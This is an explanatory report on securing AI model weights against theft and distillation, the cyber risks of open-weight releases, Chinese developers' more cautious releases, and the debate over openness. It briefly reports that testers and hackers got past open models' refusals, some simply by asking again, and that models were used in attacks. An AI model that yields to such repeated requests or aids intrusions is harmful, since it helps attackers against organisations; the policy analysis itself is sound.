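If a thief copies a closed model's weights, defenders immediately lose their head start. A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter takes up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. The owner still has the original, so an auditor would find nothing missing.

A 2024 RAND study identified 38 ways to steal an AI model's weights. It estimated that protecting weights from the most capable governments would take years and require help from national security agencies. Protecting them from criminals is easier, and it matters because criminals might sell or publish a stolen model, while a government would probably keep it secret.

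Sharing weights with a trusted group is also risky. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its LLaMA model, and someone posted them online about a week later. Anthropic and OpenAI avoided this problem in 2026 by keeping their models' weights on computers that they or their cloud partners controlled. This let the two companies monitor defenders' use of the models and withdraw access.

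Rivals can copy some of a model's ability without its weights by training their own model on its answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of collecting millions of Claude's responses through fraudulent accounts. Identity checks make this harder, but they also exclude legitimate users who can't easily prove who they are.

### Limits on open release

Developers who publish a model's weights cannot recall them, and users can often remove the safeguards. AISI's testers met few refusals from open models and overcame most of them by asking again. A security consultant told Axios that hackers on Russian-language forums were already discussing in June how easy it was to get around GLM-5.2's safeguards (*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, 2026). In October, researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used a DeepSeek model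 against organisations in 14 countries (Ding and Anderson, *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*).

Chinese developers have started to release models more cautiously. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 only after two weeks of tests with vetted security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Alibaba withheld the weights of its newest flagship model, and Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of a new model before releasing it.

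Moonshot removed hacking-related data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* reported that the model scored 81.0 percent on the company's own hacking test, compared with 90.5 percent for a similar version without these measures. Nobody has independently verified the result, and the model still scored higher than its predecessor. Someone with the model's weights could try to train the missing skills back in.

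China's government may make some of this restraint compulsory. In October it proposed banning exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure or government networks, and it could also limit the use of "world-leading" language models abroad. The United States has a voluntary process for reviewing some closed models for hacking risks, but it reportedly does not cover open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Both governments have a reason to limit open release, but neither can do much about a model that the other country's developers have already published. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still help, but only at the right chokepoints.

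### The case for openness

Supporters of open models argue that wide access lets more people defend their systems. A small hospital or a volunteer programmer may never qualify for a restricted programme, but can download an open model and look for flaws without sending private data to another company. Moonshot says this could help secure neglected older systems. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that the systems that stopped an attack on his company can protect against millions more.

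Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a French nonprofit, calls Delangue's argument overstated. He points out that a ransomware gang can change tactics within a week and a hospital can't. The figures on fixing flaws support him, since many organisations already receive fixes faster than they can install them. A model that finds more flaws helps them little unless it also helps them test and install the fixes.

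Hugging Face's experience is good evidence that restricted programmes leave out people who need them. It is weaker evidence for publishing every model, because OpenAI or Anthropic could set up a procedure to give victims access within hours. They would have to decide quickly whom to trust, and an attacker might pose as a victim.

Openness can also prevent a few companies or governments from controlling who gets protection. Under the staged releases, two American companies chose which organisations could defend themselves first. Access to their models also depends on the US government. According to Anthropic, the government issued an export-control directive in 2026 to suspend all access to the company's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Foreign banks and power companies therefore have good reason to want a model that nobody can switch off.

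However, open weights spread the use of AI more widely than the power to develop it. Few organisations can train a leading model, and a developer can stop publishing its weights, as Alibaba has shown. The argument about power is still the strongest one for openness, because better emergency access would not address it.

Delaying publication could preserve many of the benefits of openness. Z.ai's two-week delay matches the average time Anthropic takes to fix one serious flaw, so it leaves no time to install the fix. In the example above, even flaws found on the first day needed six months. A developer could publish the weights after such a delay, or sooner if most users had installed the important fixes. But a delay gives defenders time only if other developers do not publish an equally capable model first.
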